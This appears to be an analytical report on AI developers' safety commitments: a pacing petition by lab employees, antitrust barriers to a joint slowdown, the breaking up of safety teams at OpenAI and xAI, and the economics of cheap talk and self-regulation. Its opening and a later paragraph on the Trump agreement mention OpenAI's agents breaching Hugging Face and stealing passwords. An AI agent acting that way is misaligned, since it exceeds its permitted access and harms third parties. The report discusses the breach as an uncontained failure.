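This partial pause is the clearest case of a leading developer slowing down, and OpenAI did it without waiting for anyone else, so competition does not make every pause impossible. But OpenAI's agents had just stolen its passwords, which gave it good reasons to stop that had nothing to do with giving society more time. Its safety policy may also have required a pause. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have reached the policy's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. Less than two months after disclosing the breach, it released a much more capable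 model, GPT-6 Astra.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities growing faster than people could understand or control them. They argued that society might therefore need the option to buy time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

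The signatories' only request was that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the pace at which AI research is automated. They did not ask the government to impose a limit, or ask their employers to slow down, share data or promise to use the tools once they existed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

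In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

The petition had 1,134 signatories at launch, of whom 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that day. The total passed 1,200 by the next day. Anthropic supplied nearly half of the names:

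| Employer | Signatories at launch | Share of staff that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – |

The shares, which thezvi quoted from a post by Andrew Trask, use slightly later counts of signatures and rough staff numbers from LinkedIn.

Some company leaders supported the petition along with their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Neither Altman nor Hassabis appears among the key signatories whom thezvi listed, and xAI was conspicuously absent. Meta was divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories'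 talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Critics attacked the petition from both sides. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. This is a reasonable challenge to Amodei, who can order a pause, but less so to an engineer who can't. The petition also concerns all frontier AI development, which one company's pause would not stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the text "softpedaling". He said phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security problems when signatories meant the end of human control. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories.

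But when nearly everyone can sign a request, a signature is little evidence of how much the signatory would sacrifice. Signing was especially easy for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI because their companies agreed with them. One signatory, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, later took the harder step of resigning, saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".

Altman's position changed quickly. The day after the petition appeared, he told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development. On a podcast he said that "we may have to" pace it so that society had time to adapt to new capabilities. When OpenAI endorsed the petition, it said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". By 12 September Altman was writing that "we need to pace the frontier".

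### September 2026: from the government to the companies

On 3 September, five state legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with outsiders able to verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The petition had not asked the companies for this. The legislators thought AI was advancing faster than governments could act, but they did not regard the agreement as a substitute for legislation.

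Amodei published an essay on 12 September that went some way towards this. As Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarised it, Amodei said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
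3. Democratic governments try to bring authoritarian governments into the arrangement, as far as that is possible.

A company can take the first step, bringing in evaluators, on its own. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman quickly said that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted, "Dario is right." Letting evaluators publish is a more credible signal than anything in the petition, because they might find something embarrassing. Having evaluators on site does not itself slow development, though. The second step would, but competition law is an obstacle to it.

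### Is antitrust law a real obstacle?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If car makers agreed to build fewer cars, buyers would pay more, and a court would normally condemn the deal whatever the makers' motives. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks similar, because subscribers would get a worse product than they would under competition.

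Safety is also hard to use as a defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies therefore have some reason for the fear, described in Lawfare, that cooperating on safety will attract scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission.

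In his essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between competitors. Governments would need to permit the talks but not take part in them. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for some weeks.

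On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the alleged harm fell on paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of what executives said in public. The plaintiffs call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, which would make it risky even to ask for permission. The weakness of the case is that executives can share an opinion without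 having an agreement. Lehane's confirmation that the companies were already working together is probably more useful to the plaintiffs than Amodei's essay.

The companies have had little success with their request. By October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration meant that the big developers were trying to protect themselves from new competitors. Unlike a waiver limited to safety conversations, a broad exemption could also shelter deals that have more to do with profits.

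Some outside experts doubted that the companies needed antitrust relief to coordinate on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for it "a ruse" and proposed ways to hold safety talks without it. The antitrust lawyer Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already had more room for joint safety work than the debate implied, and described several routes open to them, with differing levels of legal protection and oversight.

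An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed to competition law in Europe. Constantin pointed out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only comparable safe harbour it offers for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

How far the law gets in the way depends on what the companies want to agree:

- Sharing safety research or reports of incidents carries fairly little risk, as long as the companies keep prices and product plans out of it.
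- Common safety tests before a release are riskier, since a test can delay a product or exclude a small rival. Guidance would help most here. The Justice Department already has a procedure by which companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it.
- A joint limit on how fast models improve is where the obstacle is most serious, because restricting competition is the purpose of the agreement.

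Amodei's second step includes a limit of this last kind, so the worry about antitrust has some basis. But antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, or stop companies from jointly asking Congress for a binding rule. The courts protect joint lobbying even when the resulting law would restrict competition. If Congress set the limit, the companies would not need a private agreement. A developer that says antitrust law prevents a slowdown while it lobbies against binding limits is therefore using the law as an excuse.

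It's not clear that any AI company leader has used the lack of a waiver as an excuse to wait. Altman explicitly declined to do so, and OpenAI endorsed mandatory national rules that same month. By early December the developers were still exchanging proposals, including Pachocki's for common limits. The excuse would become more tempting if the talks went badly.

### The agreement with President Trump

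The only safety agreement that several companies signed in the autumn of 2026 was with the president. Brockman signed it for OpenAI, and Rozen reported that five other technology executives signed it for their companies after the Hugging Face breach. Its two main promises were independent auditors and no unintended hacking.

The agreement is voluntary, so its force comes mainly from the embarrassment of breaking it and from whatever the auditors can see and publish. The promise about hacking is also odd, because OpenAI failed to contain its agents rather than choosing to attack Hugging Face. A developer can promise only to try harder unless it knows how to control its models, and the petition's signatories were worried about losing that ability.

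The promises that Rozen described do not require any company to slow down. They put no limit on the size of a training run, the capabilities of a model or the date of its release. The auditors are the part most relevant to pacing, because a slowdown would need outsiders to check that each company was observing it.

The administration did not want a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". His argument is against the United States pausing alone. Anthropic's proposal was meant to avoid that, since it depends on developers in several countries verifiably stopping, and the petition asked the government to help find out whether such an arrangement could work. But the administration was also resisting the kind of agreement that might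 bring China into a pause. It had argued that international governance of AI would hobble the United States against China, as The Next Web noted.

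## What has happened to safety teams inside the companies?

A company can decide how many people work on safety and how much computing power they get without a rival's consent or an antitrust waiver. These decisions are therefore better evidence of its leaders' priorities than their positions on a joint slowdown, since they can always blame others if a slowdown doesn't happen.

OpenAI dissolved three safety-related teams between May 2024 and February 2026. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved a fourth, which the company denies. Former xAI employees say that company no longer has a safety team.

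### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more, but it was still a large amount for research with no foreseeable product.

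Fortune later reported that the team never got the 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The promise had looked credible because it would be expensive to keep, but only insiders could see how OpenAI allocated its computing power, and the shortfall became public after the team had gone. A public commitment restrains a company only if outsiders can check whether the company is keeping it.

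Some of the remaining members moved to other OpenAI teams where they could work on similar projects, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Others left the company, including John Schulman, a co-founder who led its alignment work and went to Anthropic that August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 were left. He thought people were "individually giving up".

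This is one former employee's estimate, and it isn't clear whether it includes people who joined later. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record in reply but did not give a different number.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, 2024 to 2026

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for the technology it was trying to build. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company, and OpenAI split up the team. The team's economists went to work for the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The remaining members joined other teams, and some projects passed to a new group called Mission Alignment.

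Brundage left on better terms than Leike. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. But he thought OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and he said that whether the companies and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He left partly because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too tight. OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company.

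Brundage also said that company culture matters so much in this field because regulation settles few of the important decisions about frontier AI, which leaves them to people at the companies. If he is right, losing a safety adviser matters more at an AI developer than at a company in a heavily regulated industry.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the Mission Alignment team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Despite its name, it was not a team of alignment researchers. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and disbanded it around the start of February 2026, moving its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist". A company spokesperson could not say where the others had gone, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, but OpenAI maintained that the whole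 company now did the team's work.

By mid-August, Achiam was already leaving his new role, along with the heads of ethics and safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

So some of the work on preparing for AGI passed from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment and was then spread across the company, where outsiders could no longer follow it. Competition plausibly explains why OpenAI denied Superalignment its computing power, which the company could use to train and run products instead. But it is a poor explanation for closing Mission Alignment, since a team of seven people promoting the mission can't have slowed OpenAI down much. Perhaps OpenAI's managers didn't find the team very useful.

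### Preparedness, 2026

The Preparedness team had the more practical job of working out whether OpenAI's models could cause or contribute to a catastrophe, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks, and designing ways to contain the danger.

OpenAI started to reorganise its safety work in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, likewise reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Heidecke.

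In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called this "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Senior staff in existing teams took over Preparedness's work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cyber, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

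OpenAI disputes that account. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an 18 August statement by a spokesperson, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to the spokesperson, OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

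The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether to call the result a team. OpenAI's statement does answer the criticism that nobody was left with an overall view of catastrophic risk, because Jain has one. But a head of safety has many other responsibilities, whereas the head of Preparedness was devoted to catastrophic risk. OpenAI also didn't say in the statement whom Jain reports to.

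In early August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached the level the company calls "critical". Preparedness existed to identify such cases, so OpenAI could evidently still do that work. The slowdown is evidence that the company still cared about catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence that the new structure works, because the structure was only days old and OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

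Some OpenAI employees were unhappy with the repeated reorganisations. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

### xAI and "everyone's job"

OpenAI's leaders say their safety work continues but is organized differently. Elon Musk has argued that an AI company shouldn't have a safety department at all.

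*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who led both research and safety, left the company in February 2026. Norman Mu, who had led a safety team there, left in the same period. Mu wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced xAI's first risk management framework, model cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) and rounds of safety training.

Two former employees then described the company anonymously to The Verge. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk equated safety with censorship. Tangermann repeats both accounts in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*.

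thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes further details from The Verge: engineers sent changes straight to the public product, for a long time without any human review, and little remained of the safety review for models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. A new organisation chart that Musk posted showed no safety team. Anonymous former employees may have grievances, but the chart came from Musk.

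When thezvi posted some of these quotations on X, Musk replied that there was no safety team "because everyone's job is safety". He contrasted this with "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He said Tesla and SpaceX had also made the safest car and the safest rocket without safety teams.

Musk did not deny that engineers had released changes without review. His description of a fake department is hard to reconcile with Mu's list, since a risk framework and safety training are real work, whatever influence the team had. But his suspicion is reasonable in general, because a company can employ a few safety researchers, mention them to journalists, and ignore their advice.

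A lawsuit from June 2026 gives a different picture of Musk's role. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads the Center for AI Safety, says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, flouted Musk's instructions. Kim claims that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the claims remain allegations. If they are true, making safety everyone's job gave Kim no way to get safety work done when his manager didn't want to do it.

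### What other developers kept or built

Anthropic hired Leike in May 2024, within weeks of his resignation from OpenAI, to lead a new team that would continue the work of Superalignment. Schulman joined in August, giving Anthropic two of OpenAI's most senior alignment researchers. In October, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, responsible for ensuring that the company followed its safety policy. The appointment gave the policy a clear owner, but it also put one executive in charge of both science and safety compliance, so anyone who objects to that combination at OpenAI has the same reason to object to it at Anthropic.

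Anthropic has maintained safety teams but is still accused of continuing its work on new models as before. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found no substantive sign in September that the company was reining in development, even as Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. A company can do safety research and develop models rapidly at the same time, and a large safety team may even make it more comfortable about moving fast.

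Google DeepMind reported in August 2024 that its AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. Kokotajlo described an exodus from OpenAI the same month, so not every company's safety team was seeing the losses that OpenAI's was. However, these are DeepMind's own figures, and a small team can grow quickly in percentage terms.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. The team had mainly worked on problems such as bias. Mark Zuckerberg had not been warning of catastrophe, so the decision contradicted his public statements less than a similar decision at OpenAI would have contradicted its leaders' statements.

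### The case for integration

Greg Brockman said OpenAI's technical advances called for "more robust" safeguards, and that the Preparedness change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". CTech, which quotes him, doesn't explain how this would work, but there are several reasons it might.

The engineers who build a model often know the most about it. A separate team may get access late, when changing the model is expensive, and then write an assessment that nobody acts on. An expert on biological weapons who works with the training team could suggest removing dangerous material from the data before training starts. The Next Web adds that many organisations have moved their computer security specialists into engineering teams for similar reasons.

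Integration can also keep engineers from treating safety as somebody else's problem. Being separate did not help Superalignment much. The team had famous leaders, a public mandate and a promise of computing power, but it still depended on others in the company to provide that power.

Musk's examples are less persuasive. thezvi pointed out that SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team, and Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team. SpaceX is the better counterexample, because Tesla's team protects factory workers, which does not necessarily make its cars safer. thezvi also denied that Tesla makes the safest car, but based this on asking four chatbots, which is weak evidence.

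Even if Musk were right about how SpaceX and Tesla are organised, both companies operate under outside supervision that AI developers mostly lack. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses SpaceX's launches, NASA had to certify the Dragon capsule before it carried astronauts on regular missions, and US regulators can make carmakers recall unsafe cars. When an AI developer abolishes its internal safety checks, there are often no external ones.

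### The case for separation

The main reason for a separate safety team is independence from deadlines. A manager whose bonus or reputation depends on launching a model in March has more motive to read ambiguous test results generously than someone with a different boss and no launch date. Tests for dangerous capabilities often give ambiguous results, so a small bias in each judgement can add up even if everyone is honest.

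A separate team also makes it clear who is responsible for safety. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer believed, regulators, journalists and colleagues know whose assessment to examine. When several groups share the job, each can reasonably believe that another is handling the problem.

Independence and ownership achieve little unless a safety team also has some power to delay a release. A team that can only advise depends on the goodwill of the people it advises, and Musk was mocking this weakness. The obvious remedy is to give the team more power, but Musk chose not to have a safety team.

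David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). He also argued that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

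The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality assurance rules for nuclear power plants, in Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, require that the people who check quality have enough authority and freedom to identify problems and verify that somebody fixes them. They must report to a high enough level of management to be independent of cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. They must also have direct access to the managers they need, but the rules otherwise allow various structures. Aviation rules are more prescriptive about posts. The Federal Aviation Administration ordinarily requires large US airlines to have a director of safety as well as a director of operations.

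By the nuclear standard, OpenAI could spread its safety specialists across the company without making them less effective, provided they could still delay a launch or go directly to somebody who could. The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers know much more about how a reactor fails than AI researchers know about how a model might, and because a nuclear regulator can shut down a plant whose managers ignore safety checkers.

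Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture, and its rush from one launch to the next, more than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A separate safety team can struggle in such a culture too, as Superalignment did. But integration depends on culture even more, because the people rushing to launch also make the safety decisions.

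### How to tell integration from reduction

"We integrated the team" and "we cut the team" can describe the same reorganisation. Five measures would help to separate them:

| Measure | Sign of integration | Sign of reduction | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | As many people spend as much time on safety as before | Specialists leave, or take on product work | Occasional estimates from journalists and former staff |
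| Computing share | Safety research keeps its share | Its share falls, or it must compete with products for each job | Almost nothing, apart from leaks |
| Reporting line | Safety staff can reach the chief executive or board directly | They answer only to the person responsible for the launch | Some senior posts |
| Power to delay | A named person or body can stop a release, and sometimes does | Safety staff can only advise | Formal powers, but rarely their use |
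| Publication record | Full reports appear at launch, including unwelcome findings | Reports are late, thin or missing | Nearly everything |

Headcount is the easiest measure to manipulate. If 30 specialists join product teams and spend half their time on safety, a company can still say that 30 people work on safety, or claim under Musk's principle that the whole workforce does. The share of working time spent on safety would be more informative, but companies don't usually publish it.

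The computing power a company gives its safety researchers is harder to fake because every experiment uses a measurable amount. Their share of the company's total can mislead if that total is growing fast, since they might receive more each year while their share falls. Whether the falling share matters depends on whether models become more dangerous as they get larger, which many of these leaders say they fear.

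At OpenAI, formal power to delay a release is held above the level of the safety staff. The company said in September 2024 that its board's safety and security committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Outsiders would need to know how often the committee has used this power or threatened to. If it has never delayed a launch, it might be weak, or managers might be fixing problems before the committee sees them because it exists.

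The publication record is the best public measure of what has happened to safety teams, though a company can have a team and still have a poor record. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. Nolan (2025) reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. xAI still had safety staff at the time, and it published its first model cards later.

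Reports can also become less frank without disappearing. Brundage left OpenAI partly because of limits on publishing. Kokotajlo complained to Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports a company suppresses.

OpenAI could settle much of the argument about Preparedness by publishing the number of full-time specialists before and after the change, their share of computing power and the name of the person who can stop a launch. Publishing this information would not help rivals much. The outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit could also check it, if the companies let them examine staffing and computing budgets as well as models.

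## Do safety statements serve to protect reputation and forestall law?

Outsiders can see little of how a company staffs its safety work or allocates its computing power, so they rely heavily on what its leaders say. According to the reputation explanation, leaders say so much about safety because, given this reliance, their statements help the company get what it wants, whether or not the leaders believe them.

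Critics use this explanation to charge either that developers talk about safety to persuade people that a law is unnecessary, or that they talk about danger to get a law that hurts their rivals. A leader who sounds alarmed and lobbies against the law doesn't fit either charge very well, because a developer trying to prevent a law should sound reassuring, and one trying to obtain a law should lobby for it.

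### What a safety statement can earn

A public statement reaches several audiences at once, and each can give the company something:

- The public can give trust. People who think a company is being careful are less likely to ask their representatives to step in.
- Recruits can give their labour, which is scarce. Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI. An employer that such people considered reckless would probably have trouble hiring them.
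- Customers can give contracts. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model will get some of the blame for its mistakes, so it has a reason to prefer a supplier with a careful image.
- Legislators can give lighter rules, or a say in how they write the rules.

Amba Kak thinks the last of these now matters most. Kak is a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission and co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which has advocated AI regulation. Kak believes public fear of AI has made it untenable for technology executives to oppose all regulation, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

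A vague statement can please all four audiences. When a company says it takes safety seriously, a recruit may expect research budgets, a customer may expect fewer mistakes, and a legislator may expect the company to accept rules. The company has promised none of these things, so nobody can show that it broke its word. But OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team contained a figure, so people could later say that OpenAI had broken it.

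### When cheap talk carries information

Vague statements can still have value after audiences learn to discount them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender never reveals exactly what it knows, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

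An example adapted from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) shows why. Suppose the danger of AI is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a developer knows the number but legislators don't. Legislators want rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, so they would set a strictness of 0.8 for a danger of 0.8. The developer wants rules 0.1 laxer, so it would prefer 0.7.

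Legislators can't simply ask for the number. If they believed the answer, a developer who knew that the danger was 0.8 would report 0.7. Legislators who expected this would add 0.1 back on, and the developer would then shade its report further. But the developer can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7:

- If it says "above", legislators assume the middle of that range and set strictness at 0.85.
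- If it says "below", they set strictness at 0.35.

A developer who knows that the danger is exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it doesn't mind which of those two levels it gets. If the danger is greater, even this developer would rather have rules that are somewhat too strict than rules that are much too weak. If the danger is smaller, it prefers the weak rules, so in either case it has no reason to lie.

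This works only if the disagreement is small. If the developer wanted rules laxer by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would give it a reason to be honest, and legislators would learn nothing from its messages. Game theorists call this "babbling". Babbling can also happen when interests are close, because a developer that everyone ignores has no reason to make its messages informative.

In the example, a warning is more informative than a reassurance because the developer dislikes strict rules, so a warning goes against its interest. A warning places the danger above 0.7, in less than a third of the scale, while a reassurance only places it somewhere below 0.7. If the developer wanted stricter rules than legislators did, perhaps to burden its rivals, the dividing line would be at 0.3 and its reassurances would be more informative. How much we can learn from Sam Altman's warnings therefore depends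 on whether OpenAI stood to gain or lose from the rules that might follow.

The model assumes that legislators know which way the developer leans and by how much, and that the developer knows how dangerous AI is. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because the two charges against developers imply opposite leanings, and developers disagree among themselves about the danger.

Who else is listening also matters. A developer might want investors to overestimate what its models can do and legislators to underestimate it. In private, it could tell each group what it wanted them to believe, but both groups hear a public claim, and an exaggeration that pleases investors may alarm legislators. Wolitzky notes that speaking in public can therefore make a sender more credible. It can also make honest communication impossible if one member of the audience is hostile enough. Executives who might have spoken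 frankly to safety researchers now know that plaintiffs in an antitrust suit are quoting their public statements as evidence.

Cheap talk can sometimes be informative even when the sender always wants the same thing. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to buy one and doesn't care which. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. By the same logic, a developer that always wants to look responsible might still be believable about which of two dangers is worse. But Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, because even a small private reason to prefer one answer might undermine it. A developer that sells cyber defence tools, for example, has a reason to rank cyberattacks as the worse danger.

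### Heading off a law

Companies can go beyond statements and voluntarily restrain themselves in the hope of avoiding a stricter law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that consumers must inform themselves, organise and lobby to get a law passed, and will do so only if the law would benefit them enough to justify the effort. If a firm voluntarily cleans up part of its pollution, consumers have less to gain from a law and may decide not to lobby for one.

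Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 50. If a voluntary pledge costs the firm 10 and cuts that chance to 30%, the law's expected cost falls to 30. The firm spends 10 to save an expected 20, and the pledge would be worth making as long as it cut the chance by more than ten percentage points. The calculation is the same whether or not the firm's leaders think their product is dangerous.

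If a law would cost a company 100 times as much as merely making a safety statement, the statement is profitable when it lowers the chance of the law by more than one percentage point. A company can therefore profit from statements that hardly anyone believes.

A pledge that benefits the firm can still leave the public worse off. Suppose the law would prevent 300 units of harm and the pledge alone would prevent 30. Without the pledge, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected harm prevented is 150 units. With the pledge, that chance falls to 30%, and the expected harm prevented is 111 units (30% of 300 plus 70% of 30). The firm is better off by 10, but the expected harm prevented falls by 39 units. The pledge alone would have to prevent about 86 units, more than a quarter of what the law would prevent, to leave the public no worse off.

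A pledge made for selfish reasons, such as avoiding a law, can still do good if it is strong enough. Maxwell and colleagues used the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat increased.

The motive to forestall law depends on a threat of regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm facing activists who can boycott it. When there is a public regulator, the firm restrains itself to preempt public rules. Without one, having the option to self-regulate hurts the firm, because activists keep up a costly boycott to push it into doing so. A developer trying to forestall law should therefore care most about its safety image when a law looks likely. Altman's two Senate hearings fit that pattern, since he said far more about safety in 2023, when Congress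 was asking how to regulate AI, than in 2025. But he would also have said less if he had become less worried.

### Do voluntary measures reduce the demand for laws?

The strategy works only if people respond to it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this with experiments measuring how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. These three groups often demand environmental rules. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped the researchers reach the activists.

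Fairly modest programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter government rules. This is more surprising for activists and officials, who deal with such matters regularly, than for voters, who have little time for the details. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

Malhotra explained the reasoning in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). Companies may be trying to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are already solving the problem and that "onerous regulations" would therefore be a waste of effort. In one of Malhotra's examples, stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, may have helped prevent a tax.

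By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that a company's announcement of a voluntary change could increase support for legislation, although this depended on people's political orientation. Their two studies, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, tested whether a voluntary change makes a law seem unnecessary or draws attention to a problem and makes people want one.

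These results may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the practice that companies had adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. Perhaps a voluntary measure makes it easier to pass a similarly strict law and harder to pass a much stricter one.

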